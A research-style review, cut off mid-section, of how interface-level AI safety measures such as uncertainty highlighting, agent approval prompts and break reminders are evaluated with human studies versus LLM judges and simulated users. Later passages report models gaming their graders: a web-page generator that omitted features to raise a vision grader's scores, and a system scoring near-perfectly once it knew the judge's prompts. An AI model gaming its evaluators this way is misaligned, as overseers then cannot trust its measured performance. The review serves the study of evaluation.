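# Human-subject and model-graded evaluation of interface-level safety interventions

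## What interface-level safety interventions are and what counts as success

An interface-level safety intervention changes the layout, emphasis or steps of using an AI system without changing the system's answer. Most work on AI safety instead changes the model, for example by training it to refuse dangerous requests or express uncertainty. An interface-level intervention acts on the person using the model, so it succeeds only if people notice it and then do something different. Testing this has traditionally meant recruiting people and watching them. Language models can now read screenshots and simulate a user, which is much cheaper, but it is unclear how far to trust the results.

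### Three examples

The first example is using color to mark doubtful passages. In Google's Gemini chatbot, a button under an answer checks its statements against Google Search. According to Google's help page *Double-check responses from Gemini Apps*, green means that the search found similar content, and orange means that it found content that probably differs or found nothing relevant. A statement stays uncolored if there is too little information to evaluate it or if it was never meant as fact. *Google Gemini*, an entry in Microsoft's guidance for designers of AI products, describes this as expressing uncertainty visually.

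Interfaces can also color text based on the probabilities the model assigns to it. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) recorded the probability that GPT-4o gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) as it wrote. They colored a token pink if its log probability fell below −0.5 and a stronger red if it fell below −1. In natural logarithms, these thresholds correspond to probabilities of about 61% and 37%.

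The second example is the approval prompt, which is used with agents, AI systems that take actions such as editing files or sending email. Before certain actions, the software around the agent pauses it, shows the user the proposed action (such as deleting a folder or paying an invoice), and waits for the user to approve or refuse. The agent proposes the same action with or without the prompt.

The third is a reminder during a long chat. In August 2025 OpenAI added a pop-up to ChatGPT: "You've been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?" The reminder doesn't alter what the model writes, but OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) lists it beside changes that do, such as a new approach to questions like whether to leave a boyfriend, meant to help the user think instead of giving an answer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* also covers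 an updated default model and added break reminders together. Combining these changes is sensible product work, but if users fare better afterwards, nobody can tell from the totals which change was responsible.

Bo and colleagues also tested two designs near the border of this definition. A fixed disclaimer under every answer counts as interface-level because it leaves the answer unchanged. Implicit Answer, which kept the reasoning but withheld the conclusion so that people had to work it out, falls outside the definition because it rewrites the answer.

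Lawmakers have also required reminders. California's Senate Bill 243 required operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human (LegiScan, 2025, *Companion chatbots*). By September 2026, twelve states had companion-chatbot laws, some with repeated notices during long conversations (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*). That month California also enacted time limits for minors (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). Unlike a reminder, which has to persuade the user, a limit that ends the session works even if the teenager reads nothing.

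### The chain from display to action

Researchers who study labels on bottles and machinery have a standard model of how warnings fail, called the communication–human information processing (C-HIP) model. It follows a warning from its source, through a channel such as a label or a screen, to a receiver. In the version Conzola and Wogalter (2001) present in *A Communication--Human Information Processing (C--HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace*, the receiver's attention must switch to the warning and stay there long enough to extract the information. The next stages are comprehension, beliefs and attitudes, motivation, and finally compliance. Processing can stop at any stage.

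In *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, Cranor adapted the model to computer security and turned it into something like a checklist of whether users notice, understand and believe the message. Cranor also added two sources of failure that matter a good deal for AI systems: people may be unable to do what the message requires, and an attacker or a technical fault may interfere with the message before it reaches them.

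For the three examples, five links will do. Each can fail in many ways, and the table gives one for each.

| Link | Color on doubtful passages | Approval prompt | Break reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | The user never presses the button that runs the check | The software classes a risky command as harmless and skips the prompt | The timer restarts when the user opens a new chat |
| Noticed | The user copies the answer without looking at the colors | After fifty identical prompts the user clicks by reflex | The user closes the pop-up in mid-sentence |
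| Understood | The user takes an uncolored sentence for a verified one | The user cannot read the command | The user takes it for a notice about usage limits |
| Believed | The user has seen orange on true statements and discounts it | The user assumes the agent would not propose anything harmful | The user thinks the advice is meant for other people |
| Acted on | The deadline is close and the user pastes the sentence anyway | Refusing would leave the job unfinished, so the user approves | The user means to stop and keeps chatting |

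The losses compound at each step. Suppose the reminder appears on everyone's screen, 60% notice it, 80% of those understand it, 70% of those believe it applies to them, and 70% of those stop. Then 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%, take a break. Wording that everyone who noticed the reminder understood would raise that only to 29%, because 40% of people would still not notice it.

Warnings can fail because users don't notice them. Cranor cites an eye-tracking study in which most people visiting secure websites did not try to look for the browser's lock icon. The icon is passive, so users can ignore it. An approval prompt is at the active end of Cranor's scale because it stops work until the user responds. The user will almost certainly click, but may not read the command first. Frequent interruptions over small risks may also teach people to ignore similar warnings about serious ones. Habituation,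 the weakening of response to a message seen many times, means that a prompt that works when first shown can fail by the hundredth time.

The chain is less rigid than it looks in the table. Cranor notes that people may skip or repeat steps. *The effects of warnings and an educational brochure*, an experiment by Visschers, Ruiter and Kools on posture at the computer, found that an on-screen warning led to more corrections than a brochure did. Questionnaires suggested that heightened attention alone explained the effect. Knowledge, attitude change and motivation seemed unnecessary, though people still had to see the warning and then move. That is plausible where the person already knows what to do, as with sitting up straight or, perhaps, taking a break from a chat. Attention alone seems less likely to help someone judge an unfamiliar command.

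Measuring an early link therefore does not show whether the last one held. For example, from July 2027, Senate Bill 243 requires operators to report each year how many crisis-referral notices they issued, but not what anyone did after seeing one.

### Trust, reliance and adherence

The last link is also the one that evaluators most easily replace with something else, usually what people say. Trust is an attitude, while reliance means acting on the system's output, which Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, stress that an observer can record. They planted plausible falsehoods in a chatbot's answers and checked how far these carried over into people's finished work. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that trust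 and reliance do not rise and fall together, because people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. For example, a lawyer can report distrusting a chatbot on a questionnaire and still paste its citation into a brief.

The usual behavioral measure for warnings is adherence, the share of people shown the warning who take the safe option. The click-through rate is the share who proceed anyway. High adherence is good only when the warning is correct, since turning back at a false alarm is also a mistake.

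People rely appropriately on an AI's answers and advice to the extent that both their over-reliance rate (the share of the AI's wrong answers they accept) and their under-reliance rate (the share of its right answers they reject) are low. The same rates apply to approval prompts, where approving a harmful action is over-reliance and refusing a harmless one is under-reliance.

Counting takes some care. If someone had already reached the AI's answer alone, agreement with it reveals nothing about reliance. Bo and colleagues therefore had people answer first, see the advice and answer again, and they counted only the cases where the first answer differed from the advice. With numerical estimates there is a further choice to make. They calculated the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves divided by the distance to the advice:

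weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who guesses 400 beans, sees an AI estimate of 800 and settles on 600 has moved halfway toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.5. Whether that counts as relying on the AI depends on the cutoff. Bo and colleagues classed 80% of trials as reliance when any movement toward the advice counted, and 33% when they required near-total adoption.

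### When less over-reliance means worse decisions

An invented example shows why one rate is not enough. An AI system answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. One group of people accepts or rejects each answer without highlighting, and a comparable group does the same with doubtful passages highlighted in color. A correct decision means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one.

| | Without highlighting | With highlighting |
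|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 70) | 63 | 49 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | 24 | 15 |
| Over-reliance rate | 80% | 50% |
| Under-reliance rate | 10% | 30% |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 69 | 64 |

People make five fewer correct decisions, because they catch nine more errors but reject fourteen more good answers. Over-reliance still falls by 30 percentage points, and a company that published only that figure could fairly call it a large improvement.

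A design's treatment effect is the average difference it causes in a given population. The highlighting's effect on over-reliance is good for users, but its effect on correct decisions is bad for them. Which effect should count depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The highlighting is worth having if accepting a wrong answer does more than 14/9, or about 1.6, times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which is plausible for a drug dose but unlikely for a restaurant tip.

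Whether highlighting helps also depends on how often the AI is right. If the acceptance rates stay fixed and *p* is the share of AI answers that are right, the share of correct decisions is 0.9*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) without highlighting and 0.7*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) with it. The two are equal at *p* = 0.6, so this highlighting helps when the AI is right less than 60% of the time and hurts when it is right more often. Experimenters often show more errors than users would ordinarily meet, to see how people react to them; Bo and colleagues sampled good and bad advice equally often. At an even split, the invented highlighting would lead to 60 correct decisions per 100, compared with 55 without it.

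Bo and colleagues divide the rate at which people follow good advice by the rate at which they follow bad advice, but this ratio can rise even when people make worse decisions overall. In the example, it rises from 90/80, about 1.1, to 70/50, or 1.4. People got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they also became warier of all advice. When the AI is usually right, they lose more by rejecting good advice than they gain by rejecting bad advice. An evaluator therefore has to choose the outcome, and how much weight to give each kind of error, before looking at the data.

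Success is harder to define for a break reminder because there is no right answer to check against. OpenAI's pop-up had two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful." Clicks on the second would show that people appreciated the reminder, but researchers would need other data to tell whether they left the chat and were better off for it.

### Three ways to evaluate a design

One way to evaluate an intervention is to ask an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares outputs or designs. The evaluator provides a description of the interface, or screenshots if the judge accepts images, along with a rubric, which is a list of criteria with a scale. The criteria might include how visible the warning is, how plain its wording is, and whether it names the risk. The judge returns a score or ranking, usually with reasons. Each verdict takes seconds and typically costs cents or less. Ibrahim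 and colleagues used judges this way on written records. They had three models label 1,339 reported AI incidents for over-reliance, counted only unanimous verdicts, and had one author validate the ratings.

A simulated user is a language model that acts or answers as a person would, often from a short description such as "retired teacher, 68, uses a chatbot for letters." An evaluator gives it a task and some version of the interface, and can then use its choices, clicks and answers to compute the same over-reliance and under-reliance rates as for people. Each step takes at least one call to the model. A hundred sessions might cost from a few dollars to a few hundred, depending on the model and the number of screenshots, and can finish the same day.

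Judges and simulated users are both forms of model-graded evaluation, in which a language model supplies the verdict. Both are also proxies. A proxy is any automated substitute for a study with people, including formulas and rule-based checkers.

In a human-subject study, researchers assign real people to different versions of a design and measure what they notice, believe or do. The researchers need a working version of each design, a task and a sample of participants. They use the observed behavior to estimate a treatment effect with a margin of error. Participant payments can be modest. Bo and colleagues recruited 400 people online for about ten minutes' work, paying each a base of $1.28 plus a bonus that averaged seven cents, or about $540 in total before platform fees. Liu and colleagues paid 77 people $25 each for sessions of about an hour and a half, or $1,925 in total. Building the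 test version, piloting it, getting ethics approval and analyzing the data account for most of the expense and can take weeks or months.

The cost of human-subject studies also grows with every variant. Bo and colleagues calculated that they needed about 100 participants per version. A team with fifty candidate wordings for an approval prompt would need 5,000 people, and would have to start again when the product changed. An LLM judge can score all fifty in minutes, as part of the automated tests developers already run on their code. Model-graded tests also avoid harming people, for example by letting an agent delete someone's files to find out whether the prompt would have prevented it.

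Designers of physical warnings faced the same pressures before language models. In *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation*, Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson (2002) held that the ideal test of a warning measures compliance in real surroundings, but acknowledged that cost and risk rule this out in many situations, if not most. Some researchers instead measured what people said they intended to do. Wogalter and colleagues also noted that very few real-world warnings had been tested for effectiveness. Similarly, if a developer about to ship a new prompt doesn't use model grading, the realistic alternative may be no evaluation at all.

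## Why a model's verdict on a design is not a measurement of its effect

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to add a warning to an AI system's answers. For any one user, let Y(1) stand for what that person does with the warning and Y(0) for what the same person does without it, counting 1 for checking the answer and 0 for not checking. In this notation, the warning's treatment effect is:

treatment effect = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

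where E means the average over the people who will use the product. Nobody can observe both quantities for one person, since someone who has seen the warning cannot go back to not having seen it. A randomized experiment gets around this by letting chance decide who sees which version. The two groups are then alike on average, even in traits nobody measured, so the difference in their behavior estimates the effect.

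An LLM judge scores a design against a rubric. It might give the version with the warning 8 out of 10 and the version without it 5, but nothing in the procedure converts that three-point difference into a change in the share of people who check. The effect also depends on who the users are. A warning might raise checking by 20 percentage points among new users and by 2 points among people who have dismissed it daily for a year, but a judge that sees only the design gives a single score for both groups.

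A simulated user at least produces the right kind of data, because it either checks or doesn't. But nothing guarantees that its choices will differ between designs the way people's do. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) describes an experiment on model responses as "correct only by assumption", whereas an experiment on people is correct by design.

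What has to be assumed is easy to write down. Call the model's answer minus what the person would really have done the error. Then:

simulated effect = true effect + (average error with the warning − average error without it)

A model can misjudge how often people check answers and still estimate a warning's effect correctly. If simulated users check 75% of answers without the warning and 90% with it, while people check 25% and 40%, both show an effect of 15 points. A model can also show an effect that doesn't exist, even if it predicts almost everyone's behavior correctly. Suppose half of people check with or without the warning, and the model is wrong about 5% of people in each condition. If its errors all undercount checking without the warning and overcount it with the warning, the simulation shows rates of 45% and 55%, a false effect of 10 points.

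*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which model-written labels were 90% accurate. Using these labels in a regression still biased the result by roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

Matching people's average behavior doesn't show that a model can measure a design's effect either. In *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap*, Nakajima (2026) had sixteen GPT-4.1 personas play repeated games in which they could cooperate or not. Their average cooperation fell within a reference range fixed in advance in three of four conditions. The experiment also varied how likely the game was to continue, and the estimated effect on cooperation was about 0.08, with an interval from roughly −0.17 to +0.33. The panel passed its check on averages,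 but the results didn't establish the size or even the direction of its response. In a version without personas, replacing and moving one piece of the instructions raised cooperation from 0 of 40 to 37 of 40.

### What a judge's situation leaves out

A model judge reads a warning because the evaluator asks about it, but a user trying to finish an email may not notice the same warning. The judge's verdict therefore leaves out noticing, which is one of the steps between display and action. A judge could be right that a break reminder's new wording is clearer, and the wording could still change little because many people never notice the reminder.

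The same thing can happen to simulated users. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, asked GPT-4o-mini whether a customer would buy a product at various prices. In a test with Coca-Cola, when they added a competitor's price to the prompt, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola if and only if it cost no more than the competitor. Real shoppers often don't look at the competitor's price, and they care about other things too. Gui and Toubia attribute the result to focalism, which is giving too much weight to whatever the question mentions. Simulated users are likely to give too much weight to a warning described in a prompt for the same reason.

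The effect of repetition is even harder to reproduce. Simulated respondents don't tire, which is a defect when testing an approval prompt because fatigue is part of what the evaluator needs to measure. Hullman and colleagues note that some researchers count this lack of fatigue as an advantage for long questionnaires. An evaluator can tell the model that it has approved fifty harmless commands today, but the model is then responding to a sentence about repetition. Only data on people can show whether its response reproduces the decline in people's attention.

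Caution also takes effort from a real user. Refusing an agent's command may mean doing the job by hand, and checking a citation takes time. A model simulating a user faces neither burden, so it might be more cautious than a person and make warnings look more effective than they are. The direction of this bias is uncertain, though, because a model trained to complete tasks might instead approve everything in order to finish.

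*Affora* (Gao, 2026), a study of interfaces for AI agents, gives some reason to expect such differences. Gao points out that design principles written for people assume lasting memory, learned conventions and physical effort, whereas an agent may read each screen afresh. In Gao's tests, adding a confirmation step made the interaction more work for agents. Gao does not treat this as evidence about the safety value of confirmation, which depends on someone stopping to think.

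### What page code leaves out

Many automated evaluators work without an image of the screen. *Whose Agent Are You?*, a 2026 paper on identifying web agents, sorts agents by whether they use screenshots, the page's code or DOM, or the accessibility tree. The DOM is the structured version of the page that a browser keeps in memory. The accessibility tree is an outline of labels and controls that omits some of the layout and styling.

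Gao distinguishes between an interface's painted layer, which includes color, size, spacing and motion, and its declared layer, which holds the names, states and relationships that software can read. Orange highlighting on a doubtful sentence belongs mostly to the painted layer. A judge that reads the code may not register that the orange is too pale to see on a white background. It can also err by relying on information the user doesn't have, because the code may label the passage "low-confidence" when the user sees only a color and has to guess its meaning.

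Gao tested how much appearance matters to agents by showing them five kinds of component in sixteen visual themes. Agents reading page structure completed 99.5% of tasks, the same as with the browser's standard controls. Agents working from pixels completed 92%, compared with 94% for standard controls. This consistency is useful when agents operate a website, but it is a problem when they are used to test a visual warning. If restyling a page makes no difference to an agent, its behavior is unlikely to show whether a warning is prominent or barely visible. However, Gao measured task completion, not responses to warnings.

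Developers of automated usability tests have noticed the problem. *Avenir-UX* (2026) criticizes agents that use simplified page structure because they bypass the clutter and ambiguous layouts that real users face. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) makes the same criticism of simulations that read only HTML. Both favor giving the model images.

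Screenshots restore the colors and layout but not the user's divided attention. A still image also loses timing, such as a pop-up that arrives mid-sentence. How closely judges with screenshots agree with people is an empirical question that a later section covers.

### How a warning can change the simulated population

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Intervention*, a paper from Google DeepMind and Carnegie Mellon University, that a simulated experiment could give the wrong answer even if the model could imitate every kind of person perfectly, including their distraction and fatigue. Their reason is that the model may imitate different people in the two conditions.

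Let A be the design shown, 1 with the warning and 0 without. Let L be what the prompt says about the user, such as age and sex, and let X be everything about the user, including traits the prompt doesn't mention. In a randomized trial, the average outcome under design *a* for people matching the description L is:

E[Y(a) | L] = ∫ E[Y | A = a, X, L] · P(X | L) dX

The integral takes the average behavior of each type of person under that design and weights it by how common the type is. The weights, P(X | L), don't depend on A, because a warning may change what people do next but can't change how careful they were before they saw it.

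A simulated user has no morning. The model receives the description, then the design, and only then produces behavior, filling in whatever the prompt left out from everything it has read so far. What comes out is:

E[Y | A = a, L] = ∫ E[Y | A = a, X, L] · P(X | A = a, L) dX

Each type behaves as before, and only the weights have changed, from P(X | L) to P(X | A = a, L), so the mix of people can differ between designs. Lin and colleagues call this user drift.

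They trace it to the text that models learn from. Who people are affects what they encounter, and a model that predicts text well learns to infer what a person is like from what that person encounters. Their example compares two health-coaching chatbots, each talking to a simulated 30-year-old man. One discusses exercise in technical terms, so the model may play a serious athlete, while the other keeps to generalities, so the model may play someone less active. If the second man reports being more satisfied, his chatbot may have been better, or he may have been easier to please.

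In an invented example, careful users check an answer 80% of the time and careless users 20%, and a warning changes neither rate. Without the warning, the model simulates equal numbers of each, so 50% of simulated users check. With the warning, the model treats the warning as evidence that the user is careful, and the careful share rises to 80%. The simulated checking rate then rises to 68%, an apparent effect of 18 percentage points when the true effect is zero.

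| | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Careful users in the simulation | 50% | 80% |
| Answers that careful users check | 80% | 80% |
| Answers that careless users check | 20% | 20% |
| Answers checked overall | 50% | 68% |

The simulation gives an effect of 18 percentage points when the true effect is zero. Simulating more users would make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to zero.

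Drift can also hide a real effect. Suppose the warning raises checking by 10 points in both groups, to 90% and 30%, but the model infers from it that the product's users need reminding, and the share of careful users falls from a half to a third. Overall checking is then one third of 90% plus two thirds of 30%, which is 50%, the same as without the warning. Lin and colleagues write the true effect as the observed effect minus the selection bias, the part of the difference that comes only from swapping one population for another. That bias is +18 points in the table and −10 points here.

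Giving both conditions the same persona doesn't solve this, because the persona's description leaves almost everything about the respondent unspecified. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) describes the appeal of copying one synthetic respondent into both conditions, which nobody can do with a person, but warns that changing the prompt can change the respondent that the model infers from it.

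Gui and Toubia had earlier found a form of this problem when they used GPT-4o-mini to simulate customers. When they raised a product's current price in the prompt, the model's estimates of what the customer had last paid and what competing products cost also rose. As the price increased, simulated demand rose before it fell, whereas demand fell steadily among about 1,000 people who answered similar questions. Gui and Toubia attribute the discrepancy to an ambiguous prompt. They wanted to know what happens when someone sets the price, P(Y | do(D)), but the model may have estimated what happens when the price is observed to be at that level, P(Y | D).

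Warnings can cause the same confusion because, outside experiments, they tend to appear when something is wrong. A person who sees a warning may reasonably conclude that the answer is risky and check it, which is how the warning is supposed to work. But an inference from the warning is a bias when it concerns something settled before the warning appeared, such as the user's character.

### Testing for drift and trying to remove it

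Epidemiologists use negative controls, outcomes that the treatment cannot have affected, to look for hidden differences between groups. If a flu vaccine seems to prevent broken legs, the vaccinated people probably differed from the unvaccinated to begin with. Lin and colleagues apply this idea to simulated users by asking them about traits such as race or citizenship after they have seen the design. They ask each question in a separate copy of the conversation so that the answers don't influence one another.

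They measure the gap between the two sets of answers by the total variation distance (TVD). With Z standing for the answer to the control question:

TVD = ½ Σ | P(Z | A = 1, L) − P(Z | A = 0, L) |

The sum runs over the possible answers. A value of 0 means the two distributions are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap. If a question could directly reveal whether each user in the table was careful, the TVD would be ½ × (0.3 + 0.3), or 0.3.

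Good control questions are hard to find. Race may be only weakly related to carefulness, so the racial mix could stay constant while the share of careful people rose from 50% to 80%. Asking "Do you usually check what a chatbot tells you?" measures carefulness more directly, but a warning might change how real people answer it. Chance also pushes the TVD above zero. It averages about 0.10 even without drift when a yes-or-no question has evenly split answers and each condition has 30 simulated answers.

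Lin and colleagues propose fixing this by specifying the persona in more detail. After showing the design, they ask the simulated user about further traits, pool the answers from both conditions, pick one at random and add it to the persona for both. They repeat the whole process until the TVD is low enough.

In the invented example, the pooled answers would be 65% careful, halfway between 50% and 80%. Both conditions would then show 59% of answers checked, and the false effect would disappear. But the simulated population would now be more careful than the one the evaluator started with. This doesn't bias the result here because the warning has no effect on anyone. If the warning worked only on careless users, the corrected simulation would include too few of them and understate its effect.

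Lin and colleagues acknowledge this shift and other limits. Telling a model that a user is careful differs from selecting careful users from a population. Some traits always remain unspecified, and specifying many traits can degrade the model's performance. Similarly, when Gui and Toubia expanded their personas from 14 variables to 30, the predictions improved at first and then got worse.

Lin and colleagues tested six models in three experiments to see how common drift is. In one, simulated people read a statement for or against making illegal immigration a priority and then answered a survey question about it. In the other two, a chatbot praised or criticized a book or a movie, and the simulated users rated how likely they were to read or watch it. Most models simulated each of 100 personas 30 times.

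The control answers differed substantially between conditions for most models. The exceptions, both in the movie experiment, were GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-4B, which Lin and colleagues expected to be the worst at inferring context. If that pattern holds, better models could drift more because they are better at inferring what kind of person would be in a given conversation. But the evidence is thin, and Gemma-3-4B drifted more than any other model in the survey.

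The repair reduced the TVD in the survey and for many of the models in the other two experiments, but it had little effect for GPT-OSS-20B. Adding region, income, education and marital status, the traits usually used in personas, at first increased drift in several models, while questions related to the topic reduced it. The estimated effects also changed during the first few rounds and then settled, as one would expect if drift had been distorting them.

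This is good evidence that drift occurs and changes estimates. It doesn't show that the repaired estimates are closer to the truth, because Lin and colleagues didn't run the same experiments on people. Some of the drift measured in the survey may also be a real response. One of the statements mentioned national security, and one of the control questions asked how high a priority terrorism should be, which a real person might well answer differently after reading the statement. Ordinary interface changes may also cause less drift, because a persuasive conversation about a book is a much stronger hint about the user than a new shade of orange.

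Gui and Toubia prefer another repair, unblinding, in which they tell the model that an experimenter drew the price at random from a stated range and ask it to predict what the customer will do. This reduced the error for every GPT model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o-mini, the average error in the probability of buying fell from 0.53 to 0.40, which is still large. Unblinding also changes the model's task from simulating a participant to forecasting what one will do, so it no longer has to answer as someone unaware of the experiment.

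### What happens when designers use the judge

In practice, developers will use a cheap model judge to improve a design, and its errors matter more then than when it scores a design that is already fixed. Suppose a team has a judge score fifty approval prompts and keeps the one with the highest score. If the prompts' true quality and the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed, with about the same spread, then on average about half of that prompt's lead in score over a typical prompt is error. Further rounds of rewriting and rescoring won't average the error away if the judge makes the same errors each time.

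*LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, by Laura Dietz, a computer scientist at the University of New Hampshire, describes a spiral in information retrieval, the field behind search engines. Researchers find that a judge agrees with human assessors on existing systems, so they adopt it. Developers then build the same kind of judge into new systems, to rank documents or filter training data. The new systems resemble the judge more than the old ones did, so the earlier evidence of agreement no longer covers them. Dietz compares this to defining the relevant documents as the top 20 results from BM25, a classic keyword-ranking method. BM25 would then get a perfect score whether or not it ranked documents well.

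There is some evidence for the spiral. Clarke and Dietz (2024) based their argument in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* partly on an experiment that Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) summarize in *Insider Knowledge*. A judge called UMBRELA had ranked systems much as people did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.89, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. When Clarke and Dietz used UMBRELA to reorder the systems' own results, agreement fell to 0.63, and to 0.38 among the top ten. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.38 means that the judge and the people ordered about 69% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% for guessing.

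Dietz and colleagues modified a report-writing system called Crucible to use inside information about its judge. Crucible got near-perfect scores when they gave it information such as the judge's prompts or the list of facts the judge would look for. Something like this can happen without cheating if developers train on a model similar to the judge or write similar prompts.

Using a judge can still make a product better. Reordering results with UMBRELA improved several systems, according to human assessors, and *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, a plain-language version of Dietz's argument, stresses that such gains are real. But the judge then does not reliably show how large the gains are or which of the best systems is ahead.

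Models that design interfaces are already being trained on other models' grades. *ReLook* (2025) trained a model to write web pages using scores that another model gave to screenshots. *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to build browser games, which a vision model played and graded. The trained model learned to raise its scores by simplifying the visual structure or leaving features out, because the grader tended to overlook worse visuals when more of the functions worked. Wang and colleagues fixed this by subtracting points when a page looked worse than a reference page. However, a model made the reference pages, another model judged the comparison, and automated benchmarks measured the improvement, so the fix could miss the same visual flaws as the original grader.

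A model that grades safety warnings might not account for the effect of length. Because it reads the whole text, it could give higher scores to warnings that list every risk, and a few rounds of tuning on those scores would produce a thorough paragraph that few users would read.

Dietz argues that the usual safeguards, such as using several judges or varying their prompts, eventually stop working because developers can build them into their systems too. Dietz proposes fresh human judgment in every evaluation cycle. Teams can also optimize for human responses. A team might tune a pop-up for clicks without making it help anyone, but it would still learn something true about what people click.

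### Why a proxy might work anyway

A model might still predict the effect of a warning, even though it lacks much of what a human user has. A credit score predicts who will default on a loan without resembling a borrower. What the model lacks may explain why its predictions fail, if they do, but we can only tell whether they fail by comparing its past predictions with the effects measured in people.

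Persson and colleagues make this precise with an idea from medicine, where researchers sometimes use a surrogate, such as blood pressure, in place of an outcome that takes years to observe, such as a stroke. They show that model responses can substitute for human ones under two conditions, even if models and people don't behave alike. The first, surrogacy, is that once you know the model's response and the user's characteristics, knowing which design the user saw doesn't help you predict what that person will do. The second, comparability, is that the relationship between model responses and human behavior is the same in the new case as in the data where you learned it. A statistical correction can then remove differences in scale, as a later section explains.

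Surrogacy fails if a design affects people in a way that the model's response doesn't reflect. For example, a flashing banner might irritate people into closing it, while the model's response mentions only that it is easy to see. Data on past designs can reveal such a failure, but finding none doesn't guarantee that surrogacy will hold for a new design. Persson and colleagues conclude that the assumptions are hardest to justify for new designs that nobody has tried on people, which is where models could be most useful.

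Model predictions are still attractive because they can be good enough to choose between designs. In 417 experiments from the website Upworthy, one headline was a question and the other was not. The questions had a click rate 0.116 percentage points lower on average. GPT-4o-mini, asked to estimate click rates, predicted a drop of 0.045 points, only 39% of the actual effect. But it got the direction right, which is enough if the only decision is whether to phrase headlines as questions.

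Hullman and colleagues report that model predictions correlated with human effects at about 0.85 across 70 survey experiments and at about 0.5 across 156 studies in psychology and management, though the models overestimated the effects in both. Participants in such experiments usually read the text because reading it is the task. A model that does well there can predict how people respond to a message they have read, but it may not be able to predict who will read a warning.

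To settle whether a model can predict the effects of designs, researchers need to compare the change in behavior that each design causes in people with the change the model predicts. Matching people's opinions of the designs or their average behavior isn't enough. The comparison has to cover many designs, because a model that guesses at random which of two designs works better has a one in eight chance of being right about three pairs in a row. It should also include experiments whose results the model can't have read in training, and designs that someone has already tuned to score well with the model.

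Repeated exposure needs a separate comparison. Persson and colleagues note that predicting a long-term outcome from model responses relies on two surrogates in a row, because the model's responses stand in for people's first reactions and those reactions stand in for what people do later. Even a perfect prediction of how people respond to their first approval prompt would not establish how they respond to their hundredth.

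## Controlled experiments on how AI answers are displayed

Researchers can isolate the effect of a display by preparing the AI's answers in advance, showing everyone the same ones and varying only what surrounds them. Most of the experiments below come close to this. In several, half the AI's answers were wrong, and each experiment lasted a single session. The language models that supplied the answers are all older than the ones people use now. That matters less when the answers are fixed, but today's users probably see fewer and different errors.

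### Three changes to the same advice

Bo and colleagues gave their 400 participants two logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and asked them to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. After answering alone, each person saw GPT-4o's advice either unchanged or with one of the three changes described earlier: a disclaimer, highlighting or no stated conclusion.

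The table shows the over-reliance and under-reliance rates on the LSAT questions when the advice contradicted a person's first answer.

| | Plain | Disclaimer | Highlighting | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| Under-reliance | 34% | 29% | 48% | 42% |
| Good advice followed ÷ bad advice followed | 1.17 | 1.62 | 1.35 | 1.54 |

All three changes reduced over-reliance. Highlighting and withholding the conclusion also seem to have made people warier of good advice, though this could be due to chance. If the effect of highlighting is real, then by the arithmetic used earlier for the invented example, the highlighting raises the share of correct choices only when less than about 56% of the disputed advice is right. If 80% were right, it would lower that share from about 62% to 54%.

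The disclaimer was the only change that significantly improved the ratio in the last row (p = .04). The same sentence under every answer told people to verify the information, so it didn't indicate which answers to doubt. Bo and colleagues suggest that it added just enough friction to interrupt habitual agreement without making the advice tiresome to use.

That is plausible, but the result may be due to chance. Testing three designs on two tasks gives six comparisons, and even if none of the designs had any effect, at least one comparison would have p < .05 about a quarter of the time. In the jar task, none of the designs, including the disclaimer, significantly improved the ratio under any of the three cutoffs the researchers used for reliance. Highlighting made people less likely to adopt good estimates outright (30% did, compared with 47% for plain advice), but just as likely to move toward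 them. When the advice left out the final calculation, a third of people didn't move toward good estimates at all, up from 9%, perhaps because they didn't want to do the calculation themselves.

None of the changes significantly affected how many LSAT questions people got right. Across all versions, people answered 36% of questions correctly on their own and 46% after seeing the AI's advice. They would have scored 50% by copying the AI every time. Someone who always knew whether to trust their own answer or the AI's would have scored 62%.

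### When highlighting helps

The best result for highlighting comes from *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), an early study of AI search. It asked 120 people to choose between pairs of SUVs by the ratio of cargo space to length, using a search tool that ran on GPT-3, a model that is now outdated. One group saw plain text. A second saw measurements in red if the model had assigned them a probability of 50% or less, and a third also saw the remaining measurements in green.

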